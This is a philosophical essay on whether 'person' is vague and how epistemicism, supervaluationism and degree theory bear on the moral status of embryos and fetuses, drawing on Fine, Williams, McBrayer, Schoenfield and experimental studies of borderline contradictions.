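If epistemicists are right, doubt about a borderline person is ordinary ignorance with an unusual source, and we don't need a special theory of how to act on it. Williams describes a man whose words to Mary at a party were a borderline promise to vote for her. He remembers them exactly. On the epistemicist view, he is in much the same position as someone who has forgotten what he said, and the same advice should suit them both. The comparison is still odd, because the forgetful man can ask other guests what he said, while nobody can tell the first man whether he promised. Hawthorne concedes that Cheryl has little reason to deliberate for long once she knows that her case is borderline, though she may still fear that the abortion would be wrong.

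Which advice applies depends on the kind of ignorance. Someone who doesn't know whether a button will give everybody a headache or produce a good meal is ignorant of a fact, though she knows how good each result would be. Someone who knows exactly what life in a perfect virtual reality would be like may still not know whether it would be a good life, which is ignorance about value. Williams thinks that an agent should weigh her doubts about the facts, but that her doubts about value make no difference to what she ought to do. Other philosophers dispute this.

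He shows why it matters with a simple rule that gives an outcome the value 1 if it has a certain feature and 0 if it does not. For persons, the feature might be that a person survives, and the survivor might be a borderline embryo. Suppose the agent is equally confident that the embryo is a person and that it is not, and that she could instead do something with an expected value of 0.8.

If her ignorance is factual, saving the embryo has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. She should choose the other option, and she can work this out. If she is ignorant about value, Williams does not allow her to average. The expected value of saving the embryo is then either 1, in which case she ought to save it, or 0, in which case she ought to choose the other option. She has no way of telling which value is correct.

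Williams leans towards the factual reading but knows of no compelling argument for it. The agent knows every ordinary fact about the embryo and still doesn't know how valuable its survival is, so she seems to be ignorant about value. But she knows the moral rule and is unsure only whether it applies to this embryo, which looks more like ignorance of fact.

Whether a doubt about personhood is moral or factual depends largely on what the doubter means by "person". If the word means a being with full moral standing, someone who knows everything else about an embryo and wonders whether it is a person seems to be asking a moral question. If she has already settled on a criterion such as self-awareness and wonders only whether a certain child meets it yet, her question looks factual. McBrayer's businessman is in the second position, because he knows that killing people is wrong but doesn't know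 whether anyone is in the building. Someone who cannot decide between Larmer's criterion and Tooley's is in the first position, and would still be there even if she knew exactly where the line fell on each criterion.

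## Could the word "person" have several equally good exact meanings?

Supervaluationists hold that many exact meanings of "person" fit all the clear cases, and that neither usage nor anything else makes one of them the right one. They call these admissible meanings sharpenings. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

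The classic statement of this view is Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Fine called it a sort of principle of non-pedantry, on which "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". Someone who says that a two-metre man is tall doesn't have to specify exactly what she means by "tall", because she would be right on any reasonable way of making the word exact.

### Ten sharpenings of "person"

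Suppose, for illustration, that "person" has ten sharpenings that differ only on when in pregnancy a person begins. The first puts the start at week 20, the second at week 21, and so on up to week 29. A fetus at week 22 is a person on three of the ten (those that start at weeks 20, 21 and 22), so it is indeterminate whether it is a person. At week 27 it is a person on eight of the ten, which is still indeterminate. At week 15 it is determinately not a person, and at week 35 it determinately is one.

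Each half of the claim "the fetus at week 22 is a person and the fetus at week 27 is not" is indeterminate, but the whole claim is false on every sharpening, because any start early enough to include week 22 also includes week 27. The reverse claim, that the fetus is not a person at week 22 but is one at week 27, also joins two indeterminate halves. It is indeterminate as a whole, because it is true on the five sharpenings that start at weeks 23 to 27 and false on the others.

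Fine called logical links of this kind between borderline claims "penumbral connections", and every sharpening must respect them. In his example, a blob is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, while "the blob is pink and small" is indeterminate. He concluded that we cannot work out the status of "A and B" from the statuses of A and B alone, which is a problem for degree theories that try to.

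"The fetus at week 22 is a person or it is not" is true on all ten sharpenings, so supervaluationists accept it even though neither half is determinately true. This works only if "person" has the same meaning in both halves. If "person" applied from week 29 in the first half and from week 20 in the second, the sentence would be false of this fetus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ambiguous words do allow a change of meaning within a sentence, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank".

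Penumbral connections also hold between different words. As *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023) explains, a sharpening makes the whole vocabulary exact at once and keeps related words consistent. If part of what we mean by "person" is a being that can hold preferences, then no admissible sharpening can start personhood at week 22 and the ability to hold preferences at week 25. "This fetus is a person but cannot hold preferences" would be determinately false at every week, even when the fetus's personhood and its ability to hold preferences are both indeterminate. The link holds in one direction only, since the worm with 302 neurons might hold preferences without being a person on any sharpening. Larmer, who thinks that an embryo is a person from conception, would have to reject the link or take "can" to include what the embryo will be able to do later.

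### How the sorites argument fails

Between week 19 and week 29 there are ten steps of the form "if the fetus is not a person this week, it is still not a person next week". On the sharpening that starts personhood at week 25, the step from week 24 to week 25 is false and the other nine are true. Each of the other sharpenings also makes exactly one step false, a different one each time. So each step is true on nine sharpenings out of ten, which may be why all the steps look acceptable. The claim that all ten steps hold is false on every sharpening, so the sorites argument has a false premise even though no single step is determinately false.

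Supervaluationists can therefore accept that there is a first week of personhood, because this is true on every sharpening, without accepting any particular week as the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry about whether this is honest. Someone who says that there is a last day of childhood, and then explains that she doesn't mean there is really a sharp threshold, seems to be taking back what she said.

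A raffle shows that the two statements can at least be consistent, since some ticket must win even though no particular ticket must. The raffle is an imperfect comparison, because someone eventually draws a ticket, whereas nobody ever picks a first week of personhood. Michael Tye similarly objects that if we never fix a sentence's meaning, the sentence isn't true just because it would be true however we fixed it. Fine compared a vague sentence to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it, and thought we could call such a picture realistic if every completion would be. Fine's comparison is convincing for "it is a person or it is not", but less so for "there is a first week", which sounds like a claim that there is a particular week to find.

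### Should moral standing follow the share of sharpenings?

The ten sharpenings suggest a way to measure how close a borderline case comes to being a clear one:

degree of a claim = (sharpenings on which the claim is true) / (all sharpenings)

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, uses this formula to give "The fetus is a person" degree 3/10 at week 22 and 8/10 at week 27. These degrees behave like probabilities. For example, "The fetus is not a person" has degree 7/10 at week 22, so the two degrees for that week add up to 1.

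McBrayer suggests that a being's moral standing could depend on the share of sharpenings on which it is a person. A being that is a person on only one sharpening out of 1,000 would have less standing than one that is a person on 500 of them. A fetus's standing would then rise gradually instead of jumping at a particular week, which many people find intuitive.

But it is unclear why a proportion of meanings should carry moral weight. If 3/10 were the probability that the fetus is a person, it would be a reason for caution, as it was for the businessman who didn't know whether his building was empty. McBrayer points out that supervaluationism is different because there is no hidden fact to be cautious about; we just haven't decided whether the word applies.

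The proposal also fits badly with the theory it comes from. If we assume for simplicity that a person has full moral standing and a non-person has none, then on each of the ten sharpenings the fetus at week 22 has either full standing or none. "The fetus has three-tenths of full standing" is therefore false on all ten, which makes it determinately false by the supervaluationist's test. McBrayer could say that he is only proposing how we should treat such a fetus, but then he needs a moral argument for treating it in a way that is wrong on every sharpening.

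The share may stand in for something else that matters, such as how developed the fetus is. We could then appeal to its development directly. The share would add only an exact number, which depends on how we count.

Personhood could start at any instant within some period, so there are infinitely many sharpenings. Williams notes that we then need a measure, a rule that gives each set of sharpenings a size. Suppose the possible starting points are all the instants between 20 and 30 weeks. If we give equal weight to equal stretches of time, a fetus at 27 weeks is a person on 70 per cent of the sharpenings. Someone who thinks the brain is what matters might instead give equal weight to equal increases in the number of connections between brain cells. If that number doubled every week (an invented rate), it would grow from 1 unit at 20 weeks to 128 at 27 weeks and 1,024 at 30 weeks, and the fetus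 would be a person on (128 − 1)/(1,024 − 1), or about 12 per cent, of the same sharpenings.

One could also use the share to reach a verdict, for example by counting a being as a person if most sharpenings do. In the example with ten sharpenings, the fetus would not be a person at week 23, the sharpenings would be evenly split at week 24, and the fetus would be a person at week 25. This brings back the sharp line that supervaluationists wanted to avoid. It also brings back the sorites argument. Each of the ten steps is true on nine sharpenings, so we would have to accept all ten, along with the claims that the fetus is not a person at week 19 and is one at week 29. These twelve claims cannot all be true.

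List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) give the general rule for avoiding this in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*. If the largest set of claims that clash only when taken all together has k members, it is safe to accept every claim that is true on more than (k − 1)/k of the sharpenings. Here k is at least twelve, so the share must be more than 11/12. With ten sharpenings, a claim must therefore be true on all ten, which is the supervaluationist's original test.

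### Who decides which sharpenings are admissible?

The theory depends on which sharpenings are admissible. Fine officially left admissibility undefined, though he required every sharpening to respect the penumbral connections. Williams rules out any sharpening that gets a clear case wrong, or that counts a borderline patch of colour as red while excluding a redder one. These tests are good enough when people agree that some growing capacity makes someone a person but are unsure how much of it is needed.

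They don't help much with the disagreement between Larmer and Tooley, which is about the criterion itself. Suppose we add two sharpenings to the ten, one that starts personhood at conception, as Larmer does, and one that starts it three months after birth, to represent a view like Tooley's. The number of sharpenings on which each being is a person changes as follows.

| Being | With ten sharpenings | With twelve sharpenings |
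|---|---|---|
| Zygote | 0 of 10 | 1 of 12 |
| Fetus at week 22 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 12 |
| Fetus at week 27 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 12 |
| Newborn | 10 of 10 | 11 of 12 |
| Three-year-old | 10 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

It is now indeterminate whether a zygote is a person and whether a newborn is. A claim is determinately true only if it is true on every sharpening, so adding one on which it is false removes its determinate truth. McBrayer recognizes this as the central issue. He says that if every stage of development counts as personhood on at least one admissible sharpening but not on another, the fetus's status is indeterminate throughout development.

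Calling the matter indeterminate implies that neither Larmer nor Tooley is right, so both would reject this result rather than accept it as a compromise.

We would need a reason to leave out their sharpenings, and it can't be a lack of competence with the language, since both men speak English perfectly well. List and colleagues mention a nineteenth-century court case in New York in which an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. The court ruled for the inspector, using an everyday sense of "fish" that covered all sea creatures. If both senses were admissible, it was neither true nor false that whale oil is fish oil, and the court could choose either sense without getting any fact about whales wrong. But if a court chose Tooley's criterion for "person", Larmer would think that it had got a fact wrong and allowed people to be killed.

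Fine's account suggests another reason. He thought that sharpenings complete one unfinished meaning under shared constraints, while the senses of an ambiguous word are more like separate pictures laid on top of each other. Larmer and Tooley don't seem to be completing the same meaning, so on this account supervaluationism doesn't apply to their dispute. That would mean the theory applies to "person" only after someone has chosen a criterion.

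A supervaluationist could instead require that admissible sharpenings fit the moral truth, but then nobody could say which sharpenings are admissible without first settling Larmer and Tooley's disagreement.

List and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this problem clearer. They treat sharpenings, and also rival moral theories, as perspectives, and ask how an overall verdict could depend on them. They set five conditions:

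1. The rule gives a result for any combination of perspectives, provided that each one is consistent and complete.
2. Whatever follows from true claims is also true.
3. If all perspectives agree about everything, their shared verdict is the overall one.
4. The verdict on a claim depends only on what the perspectives imply about that claim.
5. Every perspective makes a difference in at least some situation.

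The only rule that meets all five conditions counts a claim as true when it is true from every perspective. Without the fifth condition, the rule may exclude some perspectives and require agreement only among the rest. If every claim must also be either true or false, only one perspective counts, which is the structure of epistemicism. The theorem is a good answer to anyone who finds the supervaluationists' test arbitrary, but it doesn't settle which perspectives to include.

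A majority vote among criteria would not settle the matter either, because a majority can support two claims separately but reject them together. Suppose a late fetus can feel but not reason, and an AI system can reason but not feel. One criterion for being a person requires only feeling, a second requires only reasoning, and a third requires either. The fetus is a person on two of the three criteria, and so is the AI system, but both are persons only on the third.

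### Vagueness about the sharpenings

Even people who agree on a criterion may wonder why the ten sharpenings start at week 20 and stop at week 29. On the simplest version of the theory, the fetus becomes a borderline person at exactly week 20 and a determinate person at exactly week 29, so there are two sharp lines instead of one. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* similarly points out that the word "definitely" is never vague on this version.

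Fine's solution was to allow more than one admissible set of sharpenings. In one set the starting points might run from week 20 to week 29, and in another from week 19 to week 30. A fetus at week 29 is determinately a person on the first set but not on the second, so whether it is determinately a person is itself indeterminate. The choice of sets may be vague too, which requires sets of sets, and so on. Fine admitted that we have no clear intuitions beyond the second or third level. He thought that either the levels end, and a precise notion of truth becomes available, or what our language means is a vague matter.

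He has since changed his mind about borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still thinks that nobody can deny "it is a person or it is not" about any one stage, but he now rejects the long claim that joins these sentences for every stage in a series, because it implies a sharp cut-off somewhere. Williamson objects that the logic this requires rules out too many innocent inferences.

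### Forms of proof that fail

The 1975 theory keeps all of ordinary logic as long as the language has no word for "determinately". Adding such a word makes some familiar forms of proof fail, and the fetus at week 22 illustrates why.

On this theory a claim is true only if it is true on every sharpening, so "the fetus is determinately a person" follows from "the fetus is a person". In ordinary logic, if B follows from A, then "if A, then B" must be true. But "if the fetus is a person, it is determinately a person" is false on the three sharpenings where personhood starts at week 20, 21 or 22, because on those the fetus is a person but not determinately one. Ordinary logic would also let us infer "it is not a person" from "it is not determinately a person", but that inference fails on the same three sharpenings.

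Argument by cases also fails. The fetus is either a person or not a person. "It is a person" entails "it is determinately a person", and "it is not a person" entails "it is determinately not a person". Argument by cases would therefore let us conclude that the fetus's status is determinate, which is false.

Epistemicists rely on the principle that "the fetus is a person" is true if the fetus is a person and false if it is not. Supervaluationists also have to give up this principle, which many people find harder to doubt than the existence of an exact line.

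These losses may be tolerable, since most reasoning about embryos never uses the word "determinately". They are also avoidable, because Williams uses sharpenings without equating truth with truth on all of them. He thinks this approach fits naturally with ordinary logic and the view that every sentence is either true or false. On his version, "the fetus at week 22 is a person" is true or false, but it is unsettled which. This is much like epistemicism, except that Williams does not think the facts single out one sharpening as correct. He thinks the real differences between versions of supervaluationism lie in what they imply about belief, desire and choice, and that questions about truth and logic should wait until those implications are clear.

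## Can something be a person to a degree?

Degree theorists give a borderline claim a value between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true). As a fetus develops, the value of "it is a person" might rise from 0 through 0.3 and 0.8 to 1, with no moment at which the claim switches from false to true. This differs from scalar moral status, the moral view that status comes in amounts, so that a fetus could have half the status of an adult.

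### Half true and half the status

Ticket prices show that being treated partly like an adult is different from being an adult to a degree. On a railway that sells half-fare tickets to children, a six-year-old pays half the adult fare, but "she is an adult" is completely false. Suppose a museum charges adults ten dollars and lets children in free, without defining "adult". A sixteen-year-old may be a borderline adult, so "she is an adult" might be true to degree 0.5, but the museum has no five-dollar ticket.

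Having partial moral status is different from being a borderline person. Suppose that a chimpanzee has exactly half the status of a typical human adult. A person has full status, so "the chimpanzee is a person" is completely false, and the case is not borderline. Suppose instead that only two grades of status exist, full and none, and that "the fetus is a person" is true to degree 0.5. Then "the fetus has full status" is also true to degree 0.5, but "the fetus has half of full status" is completely false, because there is no half status to have.

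Even when status comes in amounts and "person" has borderline cases, a being's amount of status need not match the degree to which it is a person. For example, a being with 95 per cent of an adult's status might be a person to degree 0.5 if it is unclear whether 95 per cent is close enough to count as full.

"Half the status" can mean two things, as David DeGrazia pointed out in *Moral Status as a Matter of Degree?* (2008). A being's interests might count for less than a person's equally strong interests. Or they might count just as much, but the being has less at stake. On the second view, a mouse's pain matters as much as a similar human pain, but killing a mouse is less bad than killing a person because the mouse loses less.

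McBrayer applies degree theory to abortion. He places each stage from ovum to newborn on a scale of how true it is that a person is there, and says that a developing child deserves more moral consideration the truer this is. He likes this result because it treats similar cases similarly and needs no arbitrary line. But the step from degrees of truth to amounts of moral consideration depends on a moral premise that someone could reject while accepting everything degree theorists believe about truth.

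### The rules and the sorites

The most common version of degree theory has four rules:

- "Not A" has the value 1 minus the value of A.
- "A and B" has the lower of the two values.
- "A or B" has the higher of the two values.
- "If A, then B" has the value 1 when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise it falls short of 1 by the difference between them.

When every value is 0 or 1, these rules agree with ordinary logic.

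Suppose the truth value of "the fetus is a person" rises by 0.1 a week, from 0 at week 19 to 1 at week 29. "The fetus is not a person" is then true to degree 0.8 at week 21 and 0.7 at week 22, so the sorites step "if it is not a person at week 21, it is not a person at week 22" is true to degree 0.9. The same holds for all ten weekly steps. If the steps are one second long, there are 6,048,000 of them, each true to degree 0.9999998. Degree theorists conclude that we accept the steps because we mistake something almost completely true for something completely true.

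Each step loses a little truth, until "the fetus is not a person" has fallen from 1 to 0. As a result, a familiar form of argument no longer preserves truth. A premise true to degree 0.8 and a step true to degree 0.9 lead to a conclusion true only to degree 0.7.

This explanation works less well when the step is worded as "No single second turns a non-person into a person." That sentence denies, for each second, that the fetus is both not a person now and a person a second later. Around week 24, "it is not a person now" and "it is a person a second later" are each about 0.5 true, so the claim that both hold is about 0.5 true, and so is its denial. In ordinary logic this wording is equivalent to the "if" wording, and it sounds just as convincing, but the rules make it only half true.

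The philosopher Brian Weatherson used this point against degree theory, claiming that people find the "not both" wording most persuasive. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, tested the claim on 243 students at the University of Calgary, who ranked four wordings by how persuasively they expressed the vagueness of "heap" or "rich". Contrary to Weatherson's claim, 63 per cent ranked the "if" wording above the "not both" wording, which somewhat weakens his objection. But 67 per cent also ranked "not both" above an "either ... or" wording that has the same degree of truth under the rules, so persuasiveness doesn't simply follow degree of truth. The "not both" sentence was also clumsy (it began "The following statement is false"), which may have lowered its ranking.

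Another objection is that exact degrees replace one sharp line between persons and non-persons with a sharp line at every value, including one between the last second at which "the embryo is a person" is completely false and the first at which it is very slightly true. In Mark Sainsbury's words, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The entry suggests the reply that a triangle is a poor model of a circle, but polygons model it better as they gain sides. A degree theorist can likewise treat the numbers as a model of something that has no exact values. But then a being's rights should not depend on whether its value is 0.30 or 0.31.

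### Linked claims

At week 24, "the fetus is a person" and "the fetus is not a person" both have the value 0.5. By the rule for "and", "the fetus is a person and it is not a person" also has the value 0.5, although most philosophers think contradictions are simply false. "If the fetus is a person, then it is not a person" even has the value 1, because its two halves are equally true.

The rules also give the wrong result when a claim compares two beings. "The fetus at week 22 is a person" has the value 0.3, and "the fetus at week 27 is a person" has the value 0.8, so its negation has the value 0.2. "The fetus at week 22 is a person and the fetus at week 27 is not" takes the lower of 0.3 and 0.2, which is 0.2. But if development is what makes someone a person, this claim should be completely false wherever we draw the line. Supervaluationists get this right, because the claim is false on all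 ten of the sharpenings used earlier.

A different rule for "and" would not help, because we cannot work out the status of an "and" sentence from the statuses of its parts alone, as Fine's example of a blob on the border between pink and red showed. Degree theorists can avoid this problem by using degrees that behave like probabilities, as the shares of sharpenings do, but then they can no longer calculate the degree of the whole sentence from the degrees of its parts.

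Degrees of truth cause similar trouble with "or". In Dougherty's example, the cat Cornelius is somewhere between a kitten and an adult cat, and his owner could confidently call him "a kitten or an adult cat". But if each description is half true, the rule for "or" makes the combined description half true as well, so it is no truer than either one alone.

### Do people accept contradictions about borderline cases?

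A degree theorist could reply that philosophers are too quick to call borderline contradictions false, and that ordinary people find something right in them. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, tested this with 149 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina. He projected seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square, with the circle far from the square in the top pair, closer in each pair below, and touching it in the last. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). One group rated "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", another rated "The circle both is and isn't near the square", and two more groups rated versions with "neither".

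Average agreement was a little above 2 at both ends and reached 4.1 at the third pair, close to the scale's midpoint of 4. These averages seem to fit degree theory, on which a contradiction is never more than half true, but they understate how strongly individual students agreed. The students disagreed about which pair was the borderline one, so averaging their ratings for each pair lowered the peak. When Ripley took each student's highest rating, the average was 5.3 and the most common value was 7. Only 14 students rated every pair 1, as someone who rejects all contradictions would. A degree theorist could say that students who circled 7 meant to agree only halfway, but then it is unclear what a student who agreed completely should have circled.

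Ripley also considered whether "near" changes its meaning in mid-sentence, as "you" does when a speaker turns from one listener to another. The sentence with "both is and isn't" mentions nearness only once, so the word can't change its meaning between uses, yet students agreed with this sentence about as much as with the longer one. He concluded that the explanations that fit best are that people's standards for nearness shift while they judge the two halves of the sentence, or that borderline contradictions are fully true, a view he defends elsewhere.

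Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University a picture of five men in a police line-up, ranging from 5'4" to 6'6". The students marked sentences about each man as true or false, or chose "can't tell". For the 5'11" man, 44.7 per cent marked "tall and not tall" as true and 40.8 per cent marked it as false. More of them, 53.9 per cent, marked "neither tall nor not tall" as true.

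Of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", 11 also marked both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" as false. The degree theorists' rules above cannot explain these 11 answers, because under them "A and B" can never be truer than its less true part. Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that people usually take "tall" strictly, to mean tall on every sharpening, and relax it when the strict reading would make a sentence absurd. "Tall and not tall" then means roughly "borderline". Égré has since proposed another explanation, in which we perceive sizes with some random error and compare them with a standard that can move.

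People don't seem especially drawn to partial truth when offered it, either. In another experiment, Serchuk and colleagues told 350 students about a woman who was a borderline case of "rich" or "heavy". Seventy-six students called the plain claim that she was rich (or heavy) "partially true and partially false", while 104 called it "not true, but also not false".

None of these experiments used the word "person", and someone who agrees that an embryo "is and isn't a person" may be thinking of two criteria. The results still weaken the complaint that no competent speaker would accept a borderline contradiction, but they don't help degree theorists with the fetuses at 22 and 27 weeks. Neither Ripley nor Alxatib and Pelletier asked anyone whether a shorter man is tall while a taller one is not, and few people seem likely to agree to that even slightly. This makes the 0.2 a more serious problem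 for degree theory than the half-true contradiction.

### Rights that grow

Kerckhove and Waller thought that degrees of truth would be useless in the abortion debate, because we would still have to decide whether a being with "a .5 degree of personhood, or .01, or .001" has rights. McBrayer calls this unfair, since rights need not be all or nothing. He quotes the philosopher Norman Gillespie, who argued in *Abortion and Human Rights* (1977) that a being's rights grow stronger as it develops. A newly conceived embryo would have a minimal right to live, and a fetus close to birth a much stronger one, though still weaker than its mother's. On Gillespie's view, when their rights conflict, we should compare how strong they are, which doesn't require finding the moment when a person begins.

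On this view, it takes less to override a weaker right. At six weeks, a woman's wish not to have a child might be reason enough for an abortion, while at thirty weeks perhaps only a danger to her health would be. Because an abortion either happens or doesn't, each reason must stop being strong enough at some stage, and that stage is vague too. But the reasons for and against are almost evenly balanced near that stage, so a small mistake about where it falls matters little, whereas a small mistake about an all-or-nothing line could mean killing a being with full moral status.

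Kerckhove and Waller are at least right that a truth value of 0.5 doesn't determine how strong a right should be, since a half-true claim to personhood could go with half of an adult's protection or a tenth of it. Gillespie avoids the problem by tying the strength of rights directly to development. His proposal therefore doesn't need degrees of truth, and even an epistemicist could accept it.

### Why don't adults differ in status?

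Gillespie gives the late fetus a weaker right to life than its mother because it is less developed. But a newborn is hardly more developed than a fetus on the day before birth, and a ten-year-old is less developed than her mother. Adults also differ in reasoning, self-control and concern for the future. If status rises with such capacities, a more thoughtful adult should have a stronger right to life than a less thoughtful one, and almost nobody believes this.

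John Rawls proposed a solution in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) using what he called a range property, which things have equally as long as they fall within a certain range. Being inside a circle is an example, since some points are closer to the centre than others but all are equally inside. Rawls thought that the capacity for moral personality (the two moral powers mentioned earlier) gives people equal standing in this way. Anyone who has it to a certain minimum degree is owed equal justice, and having more of it brings no greater claim, just as having a talent doesn't.

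This protects the equality of adults, but it brings back a vague threshold. A circle has an exact edge, whereas "enough of a capacity for a sense of justice" has none, and a sorites argument can start from any child who is slowly acquiring that capacity. The vagueness matters more if beings below the minimum have no status, or far less, because a large difference in status then depends on a boundary that nobody can locate.

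If status instead rises gradually up to the minimum and stays level afterwards, the vagueness matters little. Suppose capacity runs from 0 to 100, full status begins at about 50, and status below that point is proportional to capacity. A being at 49 has full status if the minimum is 49, 98 per cent of it if the minimum is 50, and about 96 per cent if the minimum is 51. "It is a person" could be true of this being to degree 0.5, although its status is in little doubt.

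The level part still needs a justification. Critics of range properties ask why extra capacity should matter so much at 40 and not at all at 60. Rawls's reason is that a being able to act justly towards others is owed justice in return, and that any further ability is a natural advantage like strength or musical talent. This plausibly justifies treating all adults who can cooperate as equals, but it doesn't explain why status should rise gradually below the minimum. Rawls didn't think children's status rises gradually. He held that a being with the capacity should have full protection whether or not it has developed the capacity yet. On this view, a newborn has the same standing as its mother, which makes the view hard to combine with Gillespie's.

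Other philosophers allow for degrees in part of their accounts. Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), holds that killing a being below a certain threshold is more wrong the stronger its interest in continuing to live, while killing any person above the threshold is equally wrong. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), argues that status rises with mental capacities across species. Because people's mental capacities also differ, he suggests that the moral rules we use in practice should sort beings into a few broad levels, with all ordinary adults on the same one.

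Adults with severe cognitive disabilities pose a problem for each of these views, because their capacities may never reach a demanding minimum. Lowering the minimum enough to include all of them would probably also include many animals, and leaving it where it is would give some human adults less than full status. Most people reject both results, which is one reason some philosophers base full status on being human instead of on any capacity that comes in degrees.

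## Is the vagueness in our words or in the beings themselves?

In 1924 James Hutton Kidd crossed a Red Delicious apple with a Cox's Orange Pippin and got a fruit somewhere between red and orange. He couldn't decide which it was, and the apple became Kidd's Orange Red. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, points out that you could hold this apple and measure the light it reflects without learning whether it is red, and that this probably wouldn't trouble you. Most philosophers would say that the vagueness is in language, because English speakers have never settled how much orange a red thing may contain. A fruit company that needed an answer could draw up a colour chart without being mistaken about the apple.

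Supervaluationists treat "person" the same way. This seems to imply that a community could settle who is a person by deciding how to talk, for example by agreeing that "person" applies from the twenty-fourth week of pregnancy.

Many people find this unacceptable, because a decision about "person" affects who may be killed. If a parliament chose a later week because an earlier one was inconvenient, we would want to know whether it had wronged the fetuses between those weeks. Constantinescu thinks trying to settle moral borderline cases by decree is inappropriate and often shows confusion about the concept. He suggests that ambivalence can be the right response to a hard case, since we criticise people who don't feel the force of the considerations on both sides.

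A defender of the verbal view can reply that voting to give "person" a new meaning doesn't change what we owe a fetus. The sentence "this fetus is a person" may become true, but only because its meaning has changed, and the question people were asking before the vote is still unsettled. This is a good reply, but it leaves the defender with an odd account of a woman who lies awake over an abortion, because she doesn't seem to be worrying about a gap in the English language.

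### Schoenfield's argument

Schoenfield argues that if moral facts are really out there, their vagueness must be out there too. Her argument concerns the word "permissible" and has these steps:

1. Moral properties such as permissibility are part of the basic structure of the world, and they do not depend on how anyone thinks or talks. Philosophers call this robust moral realism.
2. Some acts are borderline cases of permissibility.
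3. If this vagueness is not in the world, it comes from our language or from our ignorance.
4. If it comes only from our language, then small changes in how people use "permissible" either would change what the word refers to or would not.
5. If they would, then data about usage could settle a moral question, which is absurd.
6. If they would not, the vagueness would remain even for ideal speakers, so it doesn't come only from our language.
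7. It doesn't come from our ignorance either.
8. So the vagueness is in the world.

Ontic vagueness is vagueness in the world itself. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes counts vagueness as ontic if it would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language, meaning one with exactly the words needed to describe completely and accurately how things fundamentally are.

To explain the fifth step, she imagines a community called Liberal, whose members use "permissible" a little more generously than we do. They call it permissible to look away from a small child in a park for 50 seconds, and we (she supposes) call it impermissible. On what she calls a shifty view, both communities speak truly, because their words refer to slightly different properties. Her objection is about what counts as evidence on this view, and she doesn't claim that the view lets usage make acts permissible.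 She illustrates the objection with a story about Cheryl and a linguistic anthropologist. Surveys of usage seem to be the wrong kind of evidence about whether Cheryl may have an abortion, though nobody would mind if they settled whether a man is bald.

The sixth step concerns what she calls rigid views, on which small shifts in usage do not change what "permissible" refers to. This is unusual for a vague word, so it needs an explanation, and she considers two.

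One option is reference magnetism, an idea associated with David Lewis. Some properties are more natural than others, and a word tends to refer to a natural property even if speakers apply the word slightly inaccurately. If one exact property were the most natural candidate for "permissible", the word would refer to it despite our small mistakes, but then it would not be vague. Suppose instead that several exact properties are equally natural, each setting a different limit, from 30 to 40 seconds, on how long it is permissible to look away. If usage can rule out some of these, small differences in usage would again change what the word means. If it can't, "permissible" would stay vague even if everybody agreed without hesitation about every case. It is hard to see how even ideal speakers could make it exact, so the vagueness doesn't seem to come from speakers.

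The other explanation is conceptual role semantics, the view that a word's reference depends on its role in our reasoning. Ralph Wedgwood holds that "better" refers to whatever relation makes it correct to move from "it is better for me to do this than that" to preferring to do this. How people apply the word to particular cases doesn't affect its role. If exactly one relation fits the role, "better" is not vague. If it is indeterminate which relation fits, then a perfect language, which needs a word for that relation, will contain a vague word, and by Barnes's test the vagueness is ontic.

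For the seventh step she considers three accounts of vagueness as ignorance. On Williamson's, small changes in how we use a word shift its boundary, so it is another shifty view. Roy Sorensen holds that truths about borderline cases are unknowable because nothing in the world makes them true. She replies that this would explain our ignorance only in areas where we learn truths through causal contact with the world, and realists don't think we learn moral truths that way. On the third account, which Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor are somewhat sympathetic to, it is purely a matter of luck which of many exact properties a word refers to. If nobody could find out which property it is, some moral facts would be unknowable in principle, which many philosophers reject. If Cheryl could find out, she could settle her question by learning the outcome of a lottery, and it is hard to see why that should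 influence what she does.

Schoenfield admits that vagueness might come from language and ignorance together, or from some feature of language that nobody has described yet. She also does not defend ontic vagueness, which many philosophers think makes no sense. Anyone who agrees with them can reject her conclusion and infer instead that robust moral realism is false, or that morality is never vague.

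### Moral twin earth

The dispute depends heavily on whether moral words keep their reference when usage changes a little. The best-known reason to think they do is moral twin earth, a thought experiment Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons published in 1992. It describes a planet where people speak a language very like English. They blame people for doing what they call "wrong", as we do, but they apply the word to slightly different acts. When they say that some act isn't wrong and we say that it is, we seem to disagree with them. If each community's usage fixed its own meaning, both could be right, and there would be no real disagreement.

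We react differently to "bald." If people on the other planet call a man bald when he has lost slightly less hair than we require, it is natural to think that their word covers slightly more men. Nobody would try to convince them that they are mistaken about baldness.

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, thinks that "person" and "conscious" are plausibly like "wrong" in this respect. Suppose the people on the other planet say that a human becomes a person at birth, and think it permissible to kill a fetus the day before. Someone who thinks that fetus is a person will say that they are making a terrible mistake, not just using the word differently. The reaction is weaker for small differences in the middle of the unclear period. If they set the start at 24 weeks and we set it at 23, it is less obvious that either of us is mistaken. Moral twin earth is therefore better evidence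 that "person" doesn't depend on usage in general than that usage has no influence at all on borderline cases. Schoenfield's opponents need to know whether it has any influence on those cases.

### Vague words that usage cannot shift

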